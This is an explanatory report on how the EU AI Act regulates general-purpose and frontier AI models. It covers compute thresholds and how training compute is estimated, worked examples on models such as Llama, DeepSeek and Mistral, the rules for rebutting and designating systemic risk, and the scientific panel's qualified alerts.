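# The EU AI Act and frontier AI: compute thresholds, safety frameworks, open-weight models and enforcement

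## What the AI Act asks of general-purpose AI models

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its text deals with particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which are large models that other companies build products on, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

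Chapter V sets two tiers of duties for the companies that supply these models. Every provider must document its model and respect copyright. Providers of models with what the Act calls "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The second tier targets frontier AI, the industry's name for the most capable models at any given time.

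### Models and systems

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A model is a component of such a system. In an FAQ on the Act, the European Commission cites recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, under which a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The chatbot that a person opens in a browser is therefore a system, while the trained network that computes its replies is a model. An AI agent, which can act on its surroundings by calling other software, will typically be a system containing at least one general-purpose model, so the rules for systems and the rules for models both apply.

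The Act's rules for AI systems depend on how the systems are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk uses, such as credit scoring or exam marking, must meet a long list of requirements. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure rules, and all other systems have no obligations. When the Commission prepared its proposal, this last group was estimated to include 85% of all systems.

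A model that one customer uses to draft emails and another to screen job applicants does not fit easily into that scheme. The Act's rules for general-purpose models depend instead on what the model can do. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems, however the provider places it on the market. Models used only for research, development or prototyping before market release fall outside the definition.

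That definition sets no compute threshold, so the Commission added one in its guidelines. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission explains that developers typically use about this much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The threshold is a rule of thumb, since a model above it may be too narrow to qualify and one below it may be general enough. It is low by frontier standards, only a hundredth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

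The model rules also apply to fewer parties than the system rules. The system rules can impose duties on importers, distributors and deployers (those who use a system in their work). Chapter V applies only to the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the Union market under its own name. An employer that buys licences for its staff to use a model already on that market has no duties under Chapter V.

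### Open-weight and open-source

A model's parameters, including its weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware and train it further. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever the licence allows. "Open-weight" is the industry's term, and publishing weights does not by itself change a provider's duties.

Article 53(2), as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, exempts a provider from some duties if it meets two conditions. The model's licence must be free and open-source, allowing people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the weights, architecture and information on usage must all be public. A company that publishes its weights but forbids users to modify the model does not qualify, even though the model is open-weight. The exemption also excludes models with systemic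 risk, whatever their licence.

### The duties of every provider

Article 53 contains four main duties, and they differ mostly in who gets to read the result.

The technical documentation is for the authorities, and the provider hands it over only on request. It covers how the provider trained and tested the model and the results of the model's evaluation. According to the European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines, its contents include architecture, data, computing resources and energy consumption.

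The provider must also prepare a separate set of documents for downstream companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems, and share it without waiting for a request. The documents cover what the model is for, which uses the provider accepts, the model's inputs and outputs, what it takes to integrate the model, and where the training data came from. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model, for example, has its own duties under the Act and can hardly meet them if it does not know the model's limits. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.

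Providers must have a policy for complying with Union copyright law. In particular, they must identify and respect the reservations that rightholders make under Article 4(3) of the 2019 copyright directive, which lets rightholders opt out of text and data mining. Providers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory arm for these models. Those established outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it before they place a model on the market.

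The obligations in Article 53 concern information and copyright. None of them requires a provider to make a model safer or to withhold it because of what it can do.

### The added duties for systemic risk

In a Q&A, the European Commission defines systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given moment, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The harm may be to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition therefore changes as the most advanced models improve. A model is classified as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or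 learning that it will.

Article 55 then adds four duties, which the European Commission outlines as follows:

- Evaluation. The provider tests the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm, and the provider has to document it.
- Risk assessment and mitigation. The provider looks for possible systemic risks at the level of the Union and reduces them, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
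- Incident reporting. The provider keeps track of serious incidents and possible remedies, and reports them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
- Cybersecurity. The protection has to cover both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

These come on top of Article 53. The table sets the duties side by side for the three positions a provider can be in.

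| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source licence, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for downstream companies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the Union (non-EU providers) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
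| Evaluation, mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Article 55 is very general. It lists no tests and sets no level of danger at which a provider must stop. Those details, to the extent they have been settled, are in the Code of Practice.

### How the two tiers arose

The tiers were a late addition. GLACIS, a compliance vendor, dates the Commission's proposal for the Act to 21 April 2021, about nineteen months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI by use and had no chapter on general-purpose models. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. According to press accounts, France, Germany and Italy were still resisting binding rules for general-purpose models in November 2023, preferring self-regulation through codes of conduct.

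Negotiators reached political agreement on 9 December 2023. The final text passed with 523 votes in favour, 46 against and 49 abstentions, according to GLACIS, and appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. It reads like a compromise between those positions, because the duties are binding but the heavy ones apply to few companies, and following a voluntary code is one accepted way for providers to show that they have met their duties.

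### The supervisor and its documents

The AI Office is part of the Commission, which has exclusive competence over the model rules. National authorities that need a provider's documentation can ask the AI Office to request it for them. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office and can send it a "qualified alert" about a model that may carry systemic risk. The Commission may then designate the model as having systemic risk.

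The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines fill in much of what Chapter V leaves open. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates the code to 10 July 2025 and the guidelines to 18 July 2025.

The guidelines cover what counts as a general-purpose model, who its provider is, and which providers can use the open-source exemption. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that reads the Act differently should expect to have to defend its interpretation.

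The Code sets out what a provider within that scope should do. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the member states have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are meant for all providers. The third chapter, on safety and security, is relevant only to providers with duties under Article 55, which the Commission describes as a "small number". Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies, and the Commission assesses whether those means are adequate.

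### The timetable

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Act's fines for model providers did not apply for the first year. Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, sets the Act's application dates. Under it, the chapter on penalties started on the same day as Chapter V, except for Article 101, which covers those fines and applied only from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026.

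The AI Office also promised that during that year it would treat signatories of the Code that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith, and would work with them towards full compliance. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce all the model duties, including with fines.

Under Article 111(3), a provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. This later deadline can also cover newer versions of the model, because the Commission interprets what counts as the same model broadly. It treats every version that a provider derives from one large pre-training run (the first and usually longest phase of training) as a single model, whatever name the provider sells it under.

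If a company released a model in June 2025, trained it further for a year, and sold the result under a new name in the autumn of 2026, it would still be the 2025 model on the European Commission's reading, and its provider would have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission accepts that the transition period may therefore cover a "release" happening now, and that finding out may require non-public details of the training process. Until then, an outsider cannot safely infer from a launch date which duties already apply.

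### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's first amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the power to fine model providers began to apply. It postpones the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that people widely describe the amendment as a postponement.

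The Omnibus postponed nothing for general-purpose models. The amending text does not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the classification rules and both tiers of duties, or the articles on supervising and fining model providers. The transition rule for older models also remains, and Mondaq's post-amendment timetable still gives the date as 2 August 2027. The Commission keeps its power to adjust the compute threshold by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The guidelines and the Code predate the Omnibus by a year, but the duties they explain have not changed.

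The changes that do affect model providers are minor. One concerns the legal standing of codes of practice. The Digital Omnibus removes the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, which is a binding measure, and instead has it publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Recital 41 explains that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Only a harmonised European standard gives that presumption, which means that the authority starts by assuming that a provider following the standard has complied. Signing the Code gives a provider an accepted way to show compliance, but not this presumption. Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, but the recital makes clear that a code assessed as adequate is sufficient.

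A larger change is that the AI Office is now the only supervisor of an AI system when one company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, except in some fields where national authorities remain responsible, including critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the administration of justice. For the systems it supervises, the office gains the powers of a market surveillance authority, including the power to inspect business premises. It can use these powers if it suspects that a chatbot breaks the rules for AI systems, but a breach of Article 53 or 55 concerning the underlying model still falls under the older, separate provisions for models.

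The amended Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including suppliers of AI models, covering the information, technical access and help that the provider needs in order to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A developer that gives its model away can therefore be exempt from the documentation duties in Article 53 and still have to conclude such an agreement when its model is used in a high-risk system. Because Article 25 belongs to the postponed rules on high-risk systems, this requirement will not apply before December 2027.

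The remaining changes are small. Model providers may now process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, under strict safeguards and only where strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. Under a new paragraph in Article 64, the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources" for enforcement, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount is still set in the Union's yearly budget.

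## Counting the compute used to train a model

A provider has to estimate how much compute went into its model before it can tell which of these duties apply. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how. The provider should make a first estimate before the main training run starts, because it has to plan its use of chips in advance and can usually foresee whether the model will reach 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is below that threshold, the provider has to keep monitoring the total for as long as the model is in use, since later training may push it over.

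FLOP counts individual arithmetic operations, while FLOP per second measures speed. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Running at half that speed, one H100 would need about 640 years to perform 10^25 operations, while 8,000 of them would need about a month. Chips work faster when they store numbers less precisely, but the Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision.

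### Counting from the hardware

One method starts from the chips. The provider multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they ran in seconds (L), the peak speed of each chip (H) and the average share of that peak they actually reached (U, the utilisation):

C = N × L × H × U

Utilisation is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period and adds the results.

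One of the annex's examples is an image generator whose training took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, or 720 million chip-seconds. The Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and a utilisation of 50%, which gives about 10^23 FLOP.

The compute estimate depends heavily on that 50% utilisation figure. *EngGPT2* (2026), a developer's report on a language model, describes a pre-training run of about 235,000 A100 hours, somewhat more than in the Commission's example. But the chips reached only 21% of their peak, and the developer puts the total for all stages of training at 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 threshold. At 50% utilisation, pre-training alone would have exceeded the threshold, at about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

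Utilisation also varies between stages of the same project. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models made by continuing the training of existing ones, applies the Commission's formula stage by stage. One small stage used 16 Nvidia B200 chips for 10,674 seconds, at a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second and 30% utilisation, which comes to 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP. For the largest model, the developers used 85% for one stage and 56% for another, and their total of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP was about 2.2 times what a uniform 30% would have given. They also calculated an upper limit of 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP by setting utilisation to 100%. This is far below the 10^25 threshold, so no error in utilisation could have put the model over it.

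### Counting from the architecture

The other method counts the arithmetic itself. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model makes a forward pass, which produces a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, this gives the approximation

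C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula leaves out the part of the work that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, which the Commission treats as negligible for large models. D includes repeats: one model in the annex went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the Commission counts about 10 trillion.

The Commission gives this formula only for dense models. Many of the largest models are now mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks. Parameters that a token does not use add no operations, so P should be the number of active parameters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the formula this way. The Commission's more general rule, which multiplies the number of full passes by the operations in each, gives the same result.

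Using total instead of active parameters can greatly inflate an estimate of training compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a series of Chinese open-weight models, reports that the largest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. Counting all of them would make the estimate about 33 times too high.

### What goes into the total

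The European Commission defines training compute differently for its two thresholds. For the 10^23 threshold, a provider counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative compute, generally including all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The cumulative count raises questions about synthetic data (AI-generated training material) and distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model. The table shows how the Commission treats these and other activities.

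| Activity | Included? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
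| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the provider discards | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Discarded samples can add a lot to the compute total. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Generation needs only forward passes, which take two operations per parameter per token, while training takes six. If the same model does both and the samples are equally long, generating the 100 uses more than three times as much compute as training on the 10.

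The Commission excludes public synthetic data from the count because a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. But a literal reading of the exclusion would also let a provider lower its count by publishing a dataset it had generated.

Failed runs do not count if their only benefit is what people learned from them. It is less clear whether to count the work lost when a run crashes and engineers restart it from an earlier saved copy. That work added nothing to the finished model, which suggests leaving it out, but the hardware method will include it unless the provider subtracts the hours spent on it. The same goes for calculations that the chips repeat to save memory.

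The compute a finished model uses to answer its users is not training compute. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the Act does not address it.

The Commission says its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. No revised version seems to have appeared. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, but this is probably a mistake for 18 July 2025, the date of the original guidelines.

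### The margin of error

Providers may use any estimation method, as long as they believe the error is no more than 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. When they notify the Commission, they give the figure to two significant digits.

With a margin that wide, if an estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. The annex has no rule on whether a provider with an estimate in that range should treat its model as above or below the threshold. Some large open-weight models of 2026 appear to fall in this range.

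### The 10^23 test

A model meets the test for a general-purpose model if its training compute exceeds 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, including speech, or generate images or video from text. The Commission emphasises language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP and had no condition on output, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission explains that it dropped several of the small models behind the draft figure as unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them only for research. The eight models in the final annex have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and their training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Only the largest model falls below the final threshold, because it trained on just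 3.3 trillion tokens, while the smallest exceeds it because it trained on 36 trillion.

In the European Commission's examples, a model trained on a broad range of text with 10^24 FLOP is likely to be general-purpose, while one trained on text with 10^22 FLOP that cannot perform a wide range of tasks is not.

Most of the other examples are specialised models that were also trained with 10^24 FLOP. Models that transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images or compose songs from lyrics all meet the criterion, but they fall outside the definition if they can do only that one task competently. A chess program or a weather model does not meet the criterion, because it generates neither language nor pictures from text.

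Conversely, the developers of *EngGPT2* classify their model as general-purpose although its 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP falls below the guidelines' 10^23 threshold. When the guidelines came out, the research institute Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that possibly were, according to The Stack.

### Worked examples

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is the simplest case. It is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

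DeepSeek-V3 trained on almost as much text, 14.8 trillion tokens according to the data company Kili Technology. But it is a mixture of experts with only 37 billion active parameters, so its training compute is about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, a third of the threshold.

Its 2026 successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, comes much closer to the threshold. DeepSeek's report gives "more than 32T" training tokens for the series, and The Decoder puts the figure for this model at 33 trillion. The model has 49 billion active parameters, so its pre-training compute comes to about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold, not counting any later training.

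| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion (all) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24, pre-training only |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 or 52 billion | Not published | 10^25 at 34 or 32 trillion tokens |

The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. It announced the model with 49 billion active parameters, which would mean that training reaches the compute threshold at about 34 trillion tokens. In its documentation, Mistral (2026) gives 52 billion, which lowers that point to about 32 trillion. Determining whether the model crossed the threshold also requires the number of tokens used in training.

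The hardware method gives a rough estimate of the compute used to train Mistral's Large 4. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that training took roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. The total is about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming 60 days of training, 30% utilisation and the peak speed *Thomson* gives for the B200, a chip of the same generation. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* gives Mistral's own figure of 3,800 chips, which lowers the estimate to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

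On these assumptions, the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP if utilisation was above 21 to 23%. That seems more likely than not, but the chips in *EngGPT2* reached only 21%, and "roughly two months" is imprecise. An estimate of 1.4 × 10^25 would also imply about 45 trillion training tokens, compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that the company's documents do not state how the model is classified under the Act.

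### Where the count goes wrong

Outsiders have to guess how many tokens Mistral used in training. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying "We do not communicate on our training datasets." The public summary of training content that the Act requires helps little, because it gives amounts only in very wide bands. In Mistral's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the small model Ministral 3 8B, the company ticks the highest band for text, "More than 10 trillions tokens". Training a model with 52 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold. But the band has no upper limit, so the same tick could also be correct for a model above the threshold.

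Compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to count, even for the provider. In this training, the model generates answers, a scoring method rates them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. The annex does not mention reinforcement learning, but its rules on parameter updates and private generated data seem to cover most of it.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* divides the compute used at this stage into generating the answers, running them through a reference model (usually an earlier copy, which keeps the new one from drifting too far) and updating the parameters. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) gives the standard figures of two operations per parameter per token for a forward pass and six for an update. Generation and the reference model each take a forward pass, so if the two models are the same size, each token takes ten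 operations per parameter. A provider that used the usual formula, which counts six, would miss 40% of the compute at this stage.

Hard problems take even more compute, because the model may need many attempts to produce an answer worth training on. If it needs 100 attempts to get one correct answer, generating those attempts takes about 33 times as much compute as one training update on that answer.

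DeepSeek-V4-Pro is so close to the threshold that compute used for reinforcement learning could determine whether it reaches it. At ten operations per parameter per token, about 600 billion tokens of reinforcement learning would raise its total from 9.7 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP.

The total can also grow after launch. Mistral put Large 4 through three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the public preview and the release of the weights. This would have added about 5 × 10^24 FLOP if the company had used all 4,000 chips at 30% utilisation, but it has not said how many chips it used. Utilisation during post-training is also hard to guess, as it was 56% in one of *Thomson*'s reinforcement learning stages and well below 10% throughout *EngGPT2*'s post-training.

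Under the rules, most of the compute behind a distilled model does not count. Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens of text and trains a new 8-billion-parameter model only on that text. Writing the text takes about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the new model takes 4.8 × 10^22. Both count towards the 10^25 threshold if the text stays private, for a total of about 8.6 × 10^23. The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama do not count, although the new model could not have learned the same things without that training. Only the new model's 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute seems to count towards the 10^23 threshold, which would leave the model below it.

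When a developer starts from another model's weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts toward the new model's total. Mistral's summary for Ministral 3 8B lists an earlier model, Mistral Small 3.1, as a dependency. Mistral has to include the compute used to produce that model's weights if it built on them, but not if it used the model only as a teacher.

DeepSeek's method for V4 shows how much this distinction can matter. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company first trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into a single model. Kili Technology reports that there were ten teachers. DeepSeek trained the experts to improve the final model, so their compute ought to count under the general rule, but the Commission excludes the training of teachers, even when the teacher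 and the student are the same model. If DeepSeek had instead averaged the experts' weights, all of that training would have counted. V4 was only 3% below 10^25 FLOP, so the extra compute might well have taken it past that threshold.

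## Deciding whether a model carries systemic risk

Under Articles 51 and 52, a general-purpose model is subject to the heavier tier of duties if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model for that tier.

### High-impact capabilities

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. The compute threshold given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page does not rise with that standard. A model can therefore exceed the threshold and still be well behind the best models of its day.

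A model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the upper tier even if its training compute is too low to trigger the presumption. In practice, it is unclear how anyone would establish that such a model has these capabilities. Article 51 calls for evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", but the European Commission had not yet specified these when it issued its guidelines.

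The notification duty also has a gap. Article 52 appears to require notification of every model with high-impact capabilities, but the guidelines currently set only two triggers: crossing the compute threshold, and doing enough further training on a model that already has such capabilities. A provider that trained a model with high-impact capabilities using 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the compute threshold, would have the Article 55 duties in principle but, on the Commission's interpretation, would not have to notify the Commission.

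### Notification

The two-week notification period starts when the model crosses the threshold or when the provider learns that it will, whichever comes first. The European Commission considers the second condition met once the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross the threshold. The notification must contain the compute estimate and explain how the provider reached it, including any approximations.

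Under Article 52(1), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission may designate a model as carrying systemic risk if it discovers the model without being notified. It can also fine the provider. Late notification does not postpone the provider's duties, which apply from the moment the model met the condition for systemic risk.

### Rebutting the presumption

A provider can contest its model's place in the upper tier by sending arguments with its notification. The provider bears the burden of proving that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks. The European Commission will assess whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question.

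The more promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to them. The provider should include benchmark results or, if the model is unfinished, forecasts of them. The Commission also strongly advises including details such as the architecture, number of parameters, training data and techniques, and the tools the model will use. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds 10^25, so a model slightly above the threshold has a stronger starting case than one at 10^26.

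The provider can also concede the model's capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risks. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason. In its view, a model that needs safeguards still poses the risks, and the safeguards are part of what Article 55 requires. This leaves the provider with few arguments, because few other characteristics would make a highly capable general-purpose model harmless.

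Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, give it access to the file and hear its response. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the duties apply while the provider waits. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider.

Even after acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, or if the provider learns that the decision was based on substantially incomplete or incorrect information. The Commission may then reverse its decision, and it can also designate the model later on other grounds.

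### A model that crosses during reinforcement learning

Suppose a company plans to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The model will cross the 10^25 threshold halfway through reinforcement learning. But if the company settles on this plan on 1 February, it knows then that the total will exceed the threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 15 February, even if pre-training does not start until 1 March.

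If the company had planned to stop at 9 × 10^24 and decided only on 1 June to add the reinforcement learning, it would have until 15 June. It could not gain this extra time by omitting a planned stage from its first estimate, because under the guidelines the estimate should be the cumulative total.

The European Commission bases the duty to notify on estimated compute, so a company whose estimate reaches the threshold has to notify even though the permitted margin of error means the true total could be below it.

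A company must submit any rebuttal with its notification, so the company that notifies in February could support its rebuttal only with forecasts. It could train smaller models, extrapolate from their scores to the full-size model, and add an estimate of the gain from reinforcement learning. The forecast would have to show that the finished model will be less capable than the most advanced models.

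The model's training compute exceeds the threshold by only 10%, and Meta used about three and a half times as much for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. This would help the provider argue that the model does not carry systemic risk, but compute alone would not settle the matter, because better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. A promise to block dangerous requests would not support the provider's argument.

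If the Commission accepted the forecast before the model crossed the threshold, the Article 55 duties would presumably never start. The company would have to notify the Commission again if the finished model turned out much more capable than predicted.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk, regardless of its compute, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Impact alone is enough, so a less capable model can qualify. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists reach, scalability and scaffolding as reasons a model behind the state of the art may still pose systemic risks. Scaffolding is software built around a model, for example to let it use tools or work through a long task.

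The criteria for designation, set out in Annex XIII, include the results of capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools, according to the European Commission. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) also lists the number of parameters and the size of the training dataset.

The Commission has a good deal of discretion in applying the annex because Recital 111, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria rather than a fixed pass mark. The Commission can also amend the criteria by delegated act. Its research service has sought outside advice on one criterion, model reach, and published *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

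A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation once six months have passed. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

| How the model enters the upper tier | When the duties start | How the provider can contest it |
|---|---|---|
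| Compute above 10^25 FLOP, with notification | When the model meets the condition | Arguments sent with the notification |
| Designation after a failure to notify | When the model met the condition, before the designation | No reassessment procedure in Article 52 |
| Designation under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider | Reassessment after six months |

Reassessment is available only for models designated under Annex XIII. Article 52 has no equivalent for a model that was classified as carrying systemic risk because of its compute and has since fallen far behind the leading models. The provider of a new model with the same capabilities could try to rebut the presumption, but the provider of the older model seems no longer able to.

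### Qualified alerts

The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The Commission has recruited 60 experts to the panel, mostly academics, and they nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Under the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert needs the support of a simple majority of the members, which is 31 of the 60.

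According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions of Article 51. It has to give the facts and its reasons. Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk as a basis for designation, but this probably makes little difference, since the Commission can also act on its own initiative.

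An alert allows the Commission to investigate, after informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It does not oblige the Commission to designate the model. If the panel needs more evidence, a third of its members can authorise a request that the Commission obtain documents from the provider. The AI Office may refuse the request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Sources differ on when this mechanism took effect. MLex reported in summer 2025 that the Commission believed it could start acting on alerts that August, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90* page lists 2 August 2026 as the date the article began to apply. This made little practical difference, because the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026.

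No qualified alert appears to have become public by December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November, describes the panel's contribution to requests for information sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports discussions of the panel's first work on cyber, biological and other risks. It mentions no alert, designation or successful rebuttal.

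A successful rebuttal could easily go unnoticed. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but does not require it to publish its decisions on rebuttals. If a model is missing from the list, an outsider cannot tell whether the provider's rebuttal succeeded, the provider failed to notify the Commission, or the model never reached the threshold.

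### The case of ESM3

ESM3 is a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user enters what is known about a protein's amino acids, shape or function, and the model fills in the rest. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* describes a fluorescent protein designed with ESM3 that was only 58% identical to its closest known relative and still glowed in experiments. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The larger versions, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, are available only through the company's online service, which has safety filters.

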